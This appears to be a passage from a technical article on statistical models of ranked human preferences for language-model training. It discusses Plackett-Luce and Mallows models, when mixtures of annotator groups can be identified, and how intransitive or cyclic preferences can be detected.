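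Tang and Feng use a different distance, the reverse major index, in a training method they call ranked choice preference optimization (RCPO). The index counts the places where a ranking puts a response immediately above one that the central order prefers, with more weight on places near the top. It is attractive mainly because it gives a simple formula for choices, in which the chance of picking a response is proportional to φ^k, where k is the number of better responses on offer. In any pair, the better response wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), no matter how much better it is.

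This version doesn't obey Luce's axiom. With φ at 0.5 and abc as the central order, a beats c by 2 to 1 when only those two are offered, but by 4 to 1 when b is also present. For the two opposed camps, the best central order is acb or cab, each of which is at distance 1 from both camps. The average distance is 1.5 for abc or cba and 2 for any order with b first. The same rankings therefore put b first under Plackett-Luce, level with the others under the standard Mallows model, and last under this version.

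RCPO extends DPO, which trains a language model directly on preferences, to whatever ranking model the developer chooses. Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on best-of-set and top-two choices, using either Plackett-Luce or their Mallows version. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, ordinary DPO won 40.2% of the time. With top-two choices, Plackett-Luce won 47.7% and Mallows 53.0%. After a correction for answer length, the three figures were 41.2%, 40.1% and 42.0%, so much of the advantage may come from longer answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the Mallows version scored 37.2% and DPO 32.6%. A single reward model, not people, produced the rankings, so the experiment tests how well each method learns from one judge and can't show how it handles disagreement.

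### Noise further down the ranking

Plackett-Luce uses the same weights at every stage of a ranking, which assumes that people choose between their two least favourite responses as carefully as they choose the best. An annotator has a reason to identify the best response, but by the last two she may be tired or may not care which is worse. If responses b and c have weights of 0.3 and 0.2, the model predicts that b will beat c 60% of the time. If the gap between their scores counts for half as much at the second choice, b wins only about 55% of the time. Fitting one set of weights to every stage then understates the differences that people perceive near the top.

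Economists saw this pattern in surveys where people ranked products or policies. As they added lower ranks to the data, the estimated effects of features such as price often shrank towards zero. *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data* (Hausman and Ruud, 1987) introduced formal tests of whether estimates from the top choices and from the lower ones differ only by sampling error, as they should if the model is right. It also proposed a version of the model that lets the amount of noise vary with rank. Hausman and Ruud took the shrinkage as a sign that people are less certain about options they like less. Many later researchers concluded that the lower ranks were unreliable.

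Yan and Yoo point out in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* that estimates can change with depth even when people rank coherently, if the random part of their preferences does not have the distribution that the model assumes. The two opposed camps are an extreme case of this. Their first choices imply a weight of zero for b and their second choices imply an unlimited weight, although nobody has judged carelessly at any rank.

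A developer who finds that weights differ by rank therefore shouldn't immediately discard the lower ranks. Tang and Feng stopped at the top two because they expected longer rankings to add noise as well as information, but they did not test full rankings. The bottom of the ranking may be useful for contested prompts, because an annotator can be indifferent between her second and third choices and still be quite sure which response she finds offensive.

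### Checking whether one score per response is enough

With pairwise data, the main check is to compare direct results with implied ones. Bakshi and colleagues took each pair of models with at least three shared opponents, estimated the odds between them from those opponents alone, and compared these with the odds from the pair's own votes. For unrelated models, the two sets of odds matched almost exactly, with a slope of 0.99 on the log-odds scale, where 1 is a perfect match. For versions of the same model, the slope was 1.28.

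They also tested whether adding three parameters, one for each kind of relation between models, improved the fit by more than chance would explain. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 177.6, and anything above about 8 is significant at the 5% level. The statistic was still 104 after they allowed for votes varying more than the model assumes.

Rankings allow several more checks. The population split between abc and cba passes the pairwise one and fails all the others:

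| Check | What a single Plackett-Luce model requires | Half abc, half cba |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a over c, direct and implied through b | Equal | Equal, both 1 to 1 |
| b's weight from pairs and from full rankings | Equal | 1 and 1.41 |
| b's weight from first choices and from second choices | Equal | 0 and unlimited |
| b's share of first places, predicted and observed | Equal | 41% and 0% |
| Share of people ranking bac or bca, predicted and observed | Equal | 41% and 0% |

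Real samples never match a model perfectly, so a developer can simulate many datasets of the same size from the fitted model, refit the model to each, and see how large the gaps become by chance. If the real gaps are much larger, one set of weights is not enough, but the size of a gap doesn't identify its cause. Near-duplicate responses, groups of annotators with opposing preferences, and fading attention can all make first choices imply different weights from later choices. Showing the same responses in different sets helps to detect duplicates and decoys, and comparing the estimates rank by rank helps to detect fading attention, though hidden groups of annotators can produce either pattern.

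## How many responses must each person rank to reveal hidden groups of annotators?

A mixture model treats a population as several groups, each with its own Plackett-Luce weights. Suppose a fraction s of annotators belong to group 1 and the rest to group 2. The chance that a randomly chosen annotator returns abc is then:

P(abc) = s × P₁(abc) + (1 − s) × P₂(abc)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the two groups' Plackett-Luce probabilities. The developer doesn't know who belongs to which group, so she has to estimate the share s and both sets of weights from the answers alone.

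A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter settings always predict different data, not counting settings that only swap the names of the groups. If two settings predict exactly the same data, collecting more data of the same kind will never show which is right. Whether a mixture of annotator groups is identifiable depends on what the annotators are asked to do. A fitting program will return a set of groups even when another set fits equally well.

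### Opposite tastes cancel in pairwise votes

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that pairwise votes can't reveal how tastes vary in a population. Each response has known features, such as how much evidence it cites, and each annotator has a taste vector β of the weights she gives these features. Her score for a response is the sum of its features weighted by β. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she prefers one response to another with probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the first response's score minus the second's.

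Someone with the opposite taste, −β, has the gap −z, and σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). If half the people have taste β and half have −β, the vote share is:

½σ(z) + ½σ(−z) = ½

Every pairwise vote ties, no matter how strong people's tastes are or which responses they compare. A population with no preferences gives the same votes.

A choice among three responses distinguishes these populations. Suppose the single feature on the basic-income prompt is how far a response supports the policy, with values of 1 for c (it would help), 0 for a (the balanced answer) and −1 for d (it would hurt). A supporter with β = 2 scores c, a and d at 2, 0 and −2, so she chooses them with probabilities proportional to e², 1 and e⁻², or about 87%, 12% and 2%. An opponent with β = −2 has the same probabilities in reverse order.

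| Population | Choose c | Choose a | Choose d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half supporters, half opponents | 44.1% | 11.7% | 44.1% |
| Everyone indifferent | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 70% supporters, 30% opponents | 61.2% | 11.7% | 27.1% |
| 40% supporters, 60% indifferent | 54.7% | 24.7% | 20.6% |

The last two populations show that the problem also occurs when votes aren't tied. In both, c beats a with 65% of the vote, a beats d with 65%, and c beats d with 69%. The 30% who oppose the policy cancel out 30% of the supporters, so any pairwise vote comes out as it would if 60% of people had no view. A developer with only pairwise votes therefore can't tell a large, strongly opposed minority from a majority who don't care.

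### What a third response adds

Chidambaram and colleagues then restate a theorem that the economist Jeremy Fox and three co-authors proved in 2012. It shows that one choice per person, among three or more responses, is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes from unlimited people. The theorem has four conditions:

- Each choice is among at least three responses.
- The features of the responses vary freely over some range around zero.
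- People's tastes are independent of the features of the responses they see.
- The distribution of tastes doesn't have very heavy tails. (Formally, its moments must satisfy the Carleman condition, which ensures that they determine the distribution.)

A small calculation shows why the third response matters. Take one response with a small feature value t and let the others have the value zero. Averaged over the population, the chance that people choose it is approximately:

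- against one other response: 1/2 + E[β]t/4
- against two others: 1/3 + 2E[β]t/9 + E[β²]t²/27

E[β] is the average taste, and E[β²] is the average squared taste, which measures how widely tastes spread around zero. Pairwise votes don't show this spread, because σ is symmetric about ½ and so the pairwise formula has no t² term. With three responses, a developer can vary t and estimate the spread from how the choice shares curve.

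The independence condition could easily fail. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that the developer assigns prompts at random, but visitors to Arena write their own, so people who ask about tax policy may also have unusual preferences about the answers. The theorem also assumes that each person's choices follow Luce's axiom. The compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often when it appears between two extremes, can violate this axiom. It would raise the share of people choosing the balanced answer and make two opposed camps look more indifferent than they are.

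### Two groups can need four responses

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, assume less structure than models based on features and tastes, because they let each group give the responses any weights. They prove that a mixture of k groups is not identifiable from full rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer responses. Two groups therefore need at least four responses, and Zhao and colleagues prove that four are enough.

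Their construction gives a concrete example with three responses:

| | Share of people | Weight of a | Weight of b | Weight of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population R, group 1 | 70% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Population R, group 2 | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Population S, group 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Population S, group 2 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In both populations, R and S, 52% of people rank a first, 29.3% rank it second and 18.7% rank it last. Because b and c are interchangeable, each of the six possible rankings is as common in R as in S. But in R both groups favour a, while in S a fifth of people belong to a group that likes it least. Even unlimited full rankings of these three responses would not show whether that group exists.

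The general proof works the same way. One response has a weight that differs between groups, and the other responses split the rest equally. A group's rankings then depend only on how often it places that response first, second and so on, which gives m numbers for m responses. With 2k such groups, where 2k is greater than m, these lists of numbers can't all be linearly independent. Zhao and colleagues show that the groups can always be divided into two sets of k that produce identical rankings when mixed in the right proportions.

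These failures may be rare. Zhao and colleagues also study generic identifiability, which allows exceptions if randomly drawn weights have zero probability of hitting one. They prove that k groups are generically identifiable from rankings of m responses if m is at least six and k is at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark means factorial.

| Responses ranked | Groups for which some weights are unrecoverable | Groups recoverable for almost all weights |
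|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 or more | 2 |
| 6 | 4 or more | 2 |
| 8 | 5 or more | up to 6 |
| 10 | 6 or more | up to 24 |

Going from four responses to ten is a large increase, and few annotators would carefully rank ten long answers. Researchers have sometimes fitted more groups than their data could support. Zhao and colleagues, for example, point to a study that found four voting blocs in an Irish election with five candidates. Four groups need at least eight candidates, and even the weaker guarantee needs at least six, so quite different blocs might fit the same ballots equally well.

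### What only a ranking of four shows

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give a simpler example, in which each group has one fixed ranking:

| | Half the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| True groups | abcd | badc |
| Alternative groups | abdc | bacd |

Removing any one response makes the two populations' rankings identical. Without d, for instance, both consist of half abc and half bac. The populations differ only in whether the people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d. On the basic-income prompt, that would be whether people who prefer balance to figures also lean towards the policy. A ranking of three responses can't show this because it leaves out one of the four.

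Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, extend the theory to partial answers. They prove that choices of the best among two or three are not enough to identify two unrestricted groups. Any of the following is enough with four or more responses:

- each person's top three, in order
- the top two from some people and pairwise choices from others
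- choices of the best among two, among three and among four

The last of these doesn't require anyone to answer more than one question, which seems to conflict with the example from Li and colleagues. In that example, both populations choose each response at the same rate from every set of two, three or four. The two are compatible because the example uses perfectly fixed rankings, which Plackett-Luce groups never have. If each response has ten times the weight of the next, people choosing among a, c and d will pick c 0.9% of the time with the true groups and 4.6% with the alternative ones. Identifying the groups then depends entirely on rare choices following the model's formula exactly. A developer would be unwise to rely on this, since misclicks could have the same effect. Full rankings of all four responses show the difference between the populations directly.

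### Why three is enough in some theorems

Fox's theorem and the one by Zhao and colleagues don't conflict, because they make different assumptions. Zhao and colleagues consider a fixed set of responses that each group can score in any way. Fox and his co-authors assume that tastes are linear in known features, and that different people see responses with different features. Each person judges only three responses, but the population judges many different sets of three, and the same tastes must explain all of those judgments.

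Suppose the weights in populations R and S came from a single known feature that sets a apart from b and c. If the developer showed people three new responses that differed twice as much on that feature, every score gap would double, and the response in a's position would get 62% of first choices in R and 68% in S. With unrestricted scores, she would learn nothing about the old responses from the new ones.

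Real reward models fall between these two cases. They generalise from one prompt to another, but they learn their features during training, and nobody knows in advance which features matter to annotators. Chidambaram and colleagues leave open the extension beyond linear scores.

Knowing the groups' sizes also helps. Tang (2020), in *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, describes a proof by Chierichetti and colleagues that two groups known to be equal in size can be identified from choices among two and three responses, even if there are only three responses. Tang shows that this can fail for other known sizes, but only for a negligible set of weights.

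Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove that two Bradley-Terry groups are generically identifiable from pairwise votes alone, given five or more responses. The exceptions include groups with exactly opposite tastes, since −β turns every weight into its reciprocal. Random weights would never be exactly opposed, but a developer studying contested prompts is looking for opposed camps. Nearly opposed groups will also give nearly tied votes, so she would need a lot of data to find them.

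### Fitting the groups

Even an identifiable mixture can be hard to fit. EM-DPO, the method of Chidambaram and colleagues, uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating who belongs to each group and fitting a model to each group:

1. Start with one copy of the language model for each group, and assume that the groups are equally large.
2. For each annotator, multiply together the probabilities that a group's model gives to all her choices, then multiply by the group's share. Dividing by the total over all groups gives her probability of belonging to that group.
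3. Set each group's share to the average of these membership probabilities.
4. Train each group's model with DPO on everyone's choices, giving each annotator's choices a weight equal to her membership probability.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose annotators fall into two groups of equal size. One annotator makes three choices, which the first group's model gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second group's model gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.504 and 0.06, so the probability that she belongs to the first group is 0.504/0.564, or 89%. Her first choice alone would have given 67%. The method therefore gets much of its power from knowing which choices came from the same person.

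If the model copies stayed identical, every annotator would fit every group equally well and the groups would never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues start with a rough grouping from a standard clustering algorithm and warn that the result can depend on this starting point. They then combine the trained models into one, minimising the largest regret of any group.

MoPLEx also uses expectation-maximization, but with Plackett-Luce probabilities for whole rankings. It assigns each ranking to a group separately, so two rankings by the same annotator can end up in different groups. It adds responses written by a language model to the bottom of each ranking. It calculates exact scores for only a few responses and estimates the others from how the score changes with the text's numerical representation. This cuts running time and memory by up to a factor of three.

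### How well the methods recover known groups

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on simulated annotators, including a pair designed to be indistinguishable in pairwise votes. They defined three personalities by how much each values five traits, and made the second the exact opposite of the first. Each simulated annotator chose once from either two or three short phrases, such as "act wild and crazy". The table shows how often the trained models predicted each personality's preferences.

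| Method | Personality 1 (30%) | Personality 2, its opposite (30%) | Personality 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices among two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models trained with the true labels | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choosing among three phrases helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but the results were still far below what was possible with the true labels. Some of the gain may simply come from more data, because choosing one phrase of three rejects two others.

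In a second experiment, 1,500 simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan each answered 32 survey questions, with answer probabilities taken from national polls. Their answers were pairwise choices, but each was labeled with the person who made it. EM-DPO predicted between 71.0% and 76.7% of choices correctly, depending on the country, and ordinary DPO between 68.1% and 75.4%. EM-DPO was slightly less accurate than ordinary DPO for Indonesia and Mexico, but it separated preferred from rejected answers by a wider margin in all four countries.

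Li and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial responses. Each response was a list of numbers, and each group ranked the responses by a different number in the list. With three or four groups, a mixture model fitted to pairwise comparisons did little better than random guessing, even with 100,000 comparisons. When fitted to longer rankings, the model recovered the groups.

Li and colleagues then tested MoPLEx on two text datasets. UltraFeedback has rankings of four responses by helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, and they treated each criterion as a group. They also used 12 demographic profiles from Persona, a dataset of pairwise comparisons. Clustering accuracy is the share of test examples that a method assigns to the right group.

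| | UltraFeedback, 4 groups | Persona, 12 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, equal groups | 25% | 8.3% |
| Best mixture of Bradley-Terry models | 27.2% | 19.6% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |

Li and colleagues report an average gain of 43.7% in clustering accuracy, but that figure matches the percentage-point gap on UltraFeedback alone. The gap on Persona is 37.5 points.

The Persona result is too good to come from preferences alone. Each example records one choice between two responses, so for any given pair, a method that uses only the choice can predict at most two of the 12 profiles, one for each outcome. If the profiles are equally common and see the same prompts and responses, its accuracy can't exceed 2/12, or about 17%. The rest of MoPLEx's accuracy probably comes from prompts or responses that are typical of particular profiles. That could be useful for prediction, but it doesn't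 show that the method can find groups of people who disagree about the same responses.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time on UltraFeedback and measured how well each version predicted the order of pairs within each group. The full method scored 75.0%. Replacing whole rankings (Plackett-Luce) with pairs (Bradley-Terry) lowered this to 71.6%, and using one group instead of four lowered it to 65.5%, so allowing for several groups mattered more than using whole rankings.

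### Can generated responses replace longer rankings?

Identifying four groups of annotators requires at least eight ranked responses, but UltraFeedback has only four per prompt. Li and colleagues try to fix this by generating more responses and placing them below the ones that annotators ranked. Without the added responses, pairwise accuracy fell from 75.0% to 70.7%.

To check the assumption that the new responses belong at the bottom, the researchers scored them with models trained on each UltraFeedback criterion. Over 81% scored below the existing responses and none reached the top two, so the assumption was usually right for these criteria, according to the models' scores. It is riskier for contested prompts, where a generated answer might express a view missing from the originals. Some annotators could like that answer best, but the method would record it as their least favorite.

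Even if the assumption is always right, the added responses can't reveal who belongs to which group. If annotators rank only a, b and c, half return abc and half return bac under both the true and the alternative groups. Adding a generated response e to the bottom changes these rankings to abce and bace in both cases. No annotator has expressed a new preference, so we can't distinguish anything that we couldn't before.

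Li and colleagues prove that adding responses can make a mixture identifiable, but their proof covers data in which any response, including a generated one, can appear among the top-ranked responses. Their method always puts the generated responses last, so the proof doesn't apply to the data it produces. The improvement in accuracy may instead come from extra training examples of poor answers. To get the benefit the theorem describes, a developer would have to ask annotators to rank the generated responses too.

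### Criteria and personas are not groups of people

Researchers test clustering on groups defined by criteria or simulated personalities because they need to know the true groups to measure accuracy. These groups are probably easier to find than groups of real annotators. Li and colleagues kept only the UltraFeedback examples where the four criteria gave different rankings, and each ranking followed a single criterion. A person usually cares about both honesty and helpfulness, and may weigh them differently for a medical question than for a joke.

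People of the same age, sex and race disagree about basic income, so even a perfect method for finding groups by preference might not reproduce demographic categories. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that preferences probably lie on a continuum and that discrete groups are a convenient approximation. If so, the number of groups is partly the developer's choice. The researchers tried several numbers of groups and chose four for both datasets, although one had only three personalities.

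With real annotators, a better test would be whether groups found in one set of answers predict the same people's answers to other prompts. This requires data linking each person to several answers.

### When several comparisons per person are enough

Linked pairs can often replace a longer ranking. In the example from Li and colleagues, asking each annotator to compare a with b and c with d distinguishes the true groups from the alternative ones. Annotators who prefer a to b all prefer c to d if the true groups are correct, and none of them do if the alternative groups are.

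Linked pairs also reveal opposite tastes, as they did for populations P and Q. If half the people have β = 2 and half have β = −2, about 40% will choose both c over a and a over d, compared with 25% if everyone is indifferent.

Linked pairs can separate R from S, which full rankings of the same three responses can't. If each answer is an independent draw from the person's group, the share who prefer a to b and also a to c is 46.6% in R and 47.2% in S. A ranking doesn't contain this information, because under Plackett-Luce it records one choice of the best response instead of two separate judgments about a. But a developer would need more than 20,000 annotators to detect such a small difference reliably.

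Finding groups takes fewer answers than learning each person's tastes. Zhang and colleagues review methods that recover groups from several comparisons by the same person. One of these, by Oh and Shah, needs only a few comparisons per person under extra conditions. Chidambaram and colleagues show that recovering one annotator's full taste vector requires her to judge at least as many sufficiently different pairs as there are features. Their formula also uses the probability that she prefers one response to another, which a single answer doesn't reveal, so in practice she would have to answer many more questions.

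In CoVal, the rankings of four responses to one prompt can identify at most two groups without further assumptions. Linking each person's rankings across several prompts could identify more, provided that people who agree on one prompt tend to agree on others.

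## Can rankings reveal intransitive preferences?

A single ranking can't reveal a circular preference, because it always runs from best to worst, but several rankings of overlapping sets can. Suppose an annotator ranks three responses in each of three separate tasks, and her rankings, best first, are abd, bcd and cad. She has then put a over b, b over c and c over a. With seven responses, an annotator could rank the sets abc, ade, afg, bdf, beg, cdg and cef, which cover each of the 21 pairs exactly once. Of the 35 ways to pick three responses, 28 can then show a cycle, because their three pairs come from three different rankings.

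Ranking seven lists of three probably takes less work than making 21 separate comparisons, but the annotator sees every pair beside a third response. That response may act as a decoy or make one of the pair look like a compromise, so a cycle across the rankings might come from how the researcher grouped the responses. Showing one pair at a time avoids this problem if the same person judges every pair.

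### A test with five responses

A cycle is easier to interpret if the researcher predicted it. *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* uses the lexicographic semiorder, a shortcut that predicts cycles, to illustrate how intransitive preferences can arise. Someone using this shortcut compares two options on one attribute first, and looks at the next only if the difference on the first is too small to matter.

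Suppose a researcher writes five answers to the basic-income prompt. Answer 1 is short and has no factual errors. Each later answer adds evidence but also one small error, so answer 5 has four errors. An annotator who puts accuracy first but ignores differences of fewer than four errors will prefer the answer with more evidence in every pair except answers 1 and 5, where she will choose answer 1.

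| Answer | Errors | Beats | Wins | Triples in which it beats both others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 |

The standard score for such a test comes from the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith, who published it in 1940. They counted circular triads, meaning sets of three items whose comparisons form a cycle. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, restate the formula for n items, where s is the number of wins each item has:

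circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all items

The first term counts all the triples. The second counts the triples without cycles, because each of those has exactly one item that beats the other two. Here there are ten triples, and the last column of the table adds up to seven, which leaves three circular triads. These are the triples that contain both answer 1 and answer 5.

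Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence is one minus the number of circular triads divided by the largest number possible. That maximum is n(n² − 1)/24 for an odd number of items and n(n² − 4)/24 for an even number, so five answers can form at most five circular triads. This annotator's coefficient is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If she started to notice a gap of three errors, every answer would win twice and the coefficient would fall to zero.

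The coefficient alone wouldn't show that she has circular preferences. Someone who flips a coin for each of the ten pairs produces three or more circular triads 53% of the time, and none 12% of the time. But a coin-flipper has only one chance in 1,024 of giving exactly the ten answers the researcher predicted.

The researcher should also randomise which response appears on the left. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand response will produce a cycle if a appears to the left of b, b to the left of c, and c to the left of a. Mixing the ten pairs with pairs from other prompts makes it harder for her to remember her earlier choices and keep to them.

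A "no preference" button would separate indifference from preference, but it introduces another kind of inconsistency. A judge may be indifferent between a and b and between b and c, yet prefer one of a and c to the other. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts this as a violation, but it needn't be a mistake, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. It makes sense to count these cases separately from cycles.

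### Do people have circular preferences?

In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May published an experiment in which 62 students chose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. Partner x was very intelligent, plain and well off. Partner y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and partner z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, and nobody had the reverse cycle. In each of these choices, the preferred partner is better on two of the three criteria, so a student who chose whoever was better on more criteria would produce this cycle.

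The result is suggestive, but May asked about each pair only once. Of the 62 students, 39 chose x over y, 57 chose y over z and 33 chose z over x. If every student had picked each answer at random with those probabilities, about 19 would have given the same cycle (62 × 0.63 × 0.92 × 0.53). The 17 cycles could therefore have come from students who were unsure about two of the three pairs.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky asked the same people to choose between the same pairs of gambles 20 times. The five gambles ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Neighbouring gambles differed only slightly in their chances of winning, so he expected people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours but the better chance when comparing the two extremes. He selected eight of 18 students because they had shown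 signs of this pattern, and most of them continued to show it.

Tversky knew that people waver, so he tested for weak stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that someone who chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, also chooses a over c at least half the time. But a person can violate it without ever having a circular preference. Suppose an annotator's ranking is abc on a third of days, bca on a third and cab on a third. She will choose a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two-thirds of the time.

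Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober made this objection in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011). They reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of supposedly intransitive people and animals, and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity was lacking. Changing but transitive preferences could explain most of the data. Their test uses the triangle inequality:

P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1

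This is the upper limit on vote shares in a transitive population, applied to one person's repeated choices. The three rates around a cycle can't add up to more than 200%.

A three-option cycle in which each option beats the next two-thirds of the time just satisfies the inequality, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. At 70%, the sum is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, which violates the inequality, so no mixture of rankings can produce that cycle, however often the person changes her mind. According to *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, if choice rates among up to five options satisfy the inequalities for every triple, some mixture of rankings could have produced them. The study applied this test to 15 choices on each of ten pairs and found preferences that were unstable but transitive.

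Passing the test is weak evidence of transitivity, though. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A half the time, and the reverse the other half, will choose each option in a pair 50% of the time and pass easily. With three options, two-thirds of all possible combinations of choice rates satisfy the inequality.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objected to another part of the method, the assumption that a person draws a new ranking for every choice. If the person instead keeps one ranking for a whole session, the answers within that session should be consistent with each other, but percentages calculated separately for each pair don't show this. An annotator who ranks abc in half the sessions and cba in the other half would produce no circular triads. One who alternates between a circular preference and its reverse would produce a circular triad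 in every session. Both would choose each option in every pair 50% of the time, so the researcher needs to keep each session's answers together to distinguish them.

The dispute is not fully settled. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor review six replications of Tversky's task and find many people violating weak stochastic transitivity in ways that a model of attribute-by-attribute comparison predicts. This is evidence that people use that shortcut, but a person whose ranking changes between choices can violate the same condition. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* agrees with Regenwetter and colleagues that violations of transitivity are relatively scarce.

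Cycles in one person's preferences are therefore probably uncommon, at least among simple options such as gambles. It is harder to say how common they are among long AI responses, which differ on many attributes and take effort to compare.

### Majority cycles without circular voters

The annotator who rotates between abc, bca and cab has the same choice rates as a population split equally among those three rankings. Such a population has a majority cycle even though every voter is transitive. This is the Condorcet paradox, which Condorcet formalised in the eighteenth century. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace the observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

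May's students also had a majority cycle, in which x beat y by 39 to 23, y beat z by 57 to 5 and z beat x by 33 to 29. But the cycle disappears without the 17 students whose own preferences were circular, because y then beats x by 23 to 22 and x beats z by 29 to 16.

The usual theoretical estimate of how often the paradox occurs assumes that each voter picks a ranking at random, with all equally likely. With three voters and three options, 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings give a cycle, or 5.6%. The rate rises towards 8.8% as the number of voters grows. If researchers repeatedly sampled a thousand annotators from population Q, in which all six orders are equally common, close to 9% of the samples would have a majority cycle. The chance that no option beats all the others is about 18% with four options and 25% with five.

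*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) extends this kind of reasoning to many AI responses. Its proof divides the responses into separate groups of three, each with at least a fixed chance of containing a cycle. If that chance is 8.8%, ten groups have a 60% chance of containing at least one cycle, and the probability approaches 100% as the number of responses grows.

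Random rankings describe most real voters poorly. Three options can form a majority cycle only if each is somebody's least favourite. For example, if nobody ranks the balanced answer on basic income below both one-sided answers, those three answers can't form a cycle. People who disagree along a single dimension, such as support for a policy, therefore don't produce cycles.

Cycles in real elections are correspondingly uncommon. Adrian Van Deemen's review *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (2014) found cycles in 25 of 265 elections drawn from 37 studies, or about 9%. That share is probably an overestimate, because researchers are more likely to write about an election with a cycle than one without. The economists Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann found cycles in under 1% of 883 three-candidate contests extracted from real ranked ballots.

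Comparable counts for human preferences between AI responses are hard to find. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers but reports intransitivity rates only for AI judges. Researchers could use CoVal's rankings of four responses to count majority cycles for each prompt, but not circular preferences in individuals.

In most other datasets, different people judge different pairs, so a cycle is weak evidence about the preferences of either the majority or any individual. If three people from population Q each judge one of the three pairs, their answers will form a cycle a quarter of the time.

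### Measuring the cyclic part of pairwise data

Counting cycles treats a vote of 51% the same as a vote of 95%. Hodge decomposition, a technique from geometry, uses the size of each vote as well. It starts with the log-odds of each pair, the logarithm of the votes for one response divided by the votes for the other. Write L(ab) for the log-odds of a over b. The curl of a triangle of responses is the sum around it:

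curl = L(ab) + L(bc) + L(ca)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, each log-odds is a difference between two scores, so the scores cancel and the curl is zero. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, define triangle-curl as the average of the squared curl over randomly chosen triples. They prove that it is zero exactly when the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model. If it isn't zero, no assignment of one score to each response can fit the preferences exactly, even with a larger neural network.

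The decomposition splits the log-odds into differences between the best-fitting scores and flows around loops. The examples below differ only in the vote between a and c.

| a over b | b over c | a over c | Curl | Cyclic share of the squared log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.69 | 11% |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2.08 | 100% |

The middle row has a cyclic part even though it contains no cycle. The majority's order is abc, but a beats c by less than it would if one score per response explained all the votes. The best-fitting scores leave 0.23 of log-odds unexplained on each pair, in favor of a over b, b over c, and c over a. The version of the Mallows model that Tang and Feng use gives exactly these votes when φ is 0.5. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) makes the same distinction between cyclicality, a component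 of the data, and intransitivity, an actual cycle in the preferences.

When some pairs have no votes, inconsistent loops can also involve more than three responses. For example, if people compare a with b, b with c, c with d and d with a, but never a with c or b with d, any inconsistency can appear only around the loop of four.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, applied the decomposition to human votes from Arena. Removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The cyclic share was 4.2%. Sampling error alone would have given 2.5% on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in 20, so a single score per model doesn't fully explain the votes.

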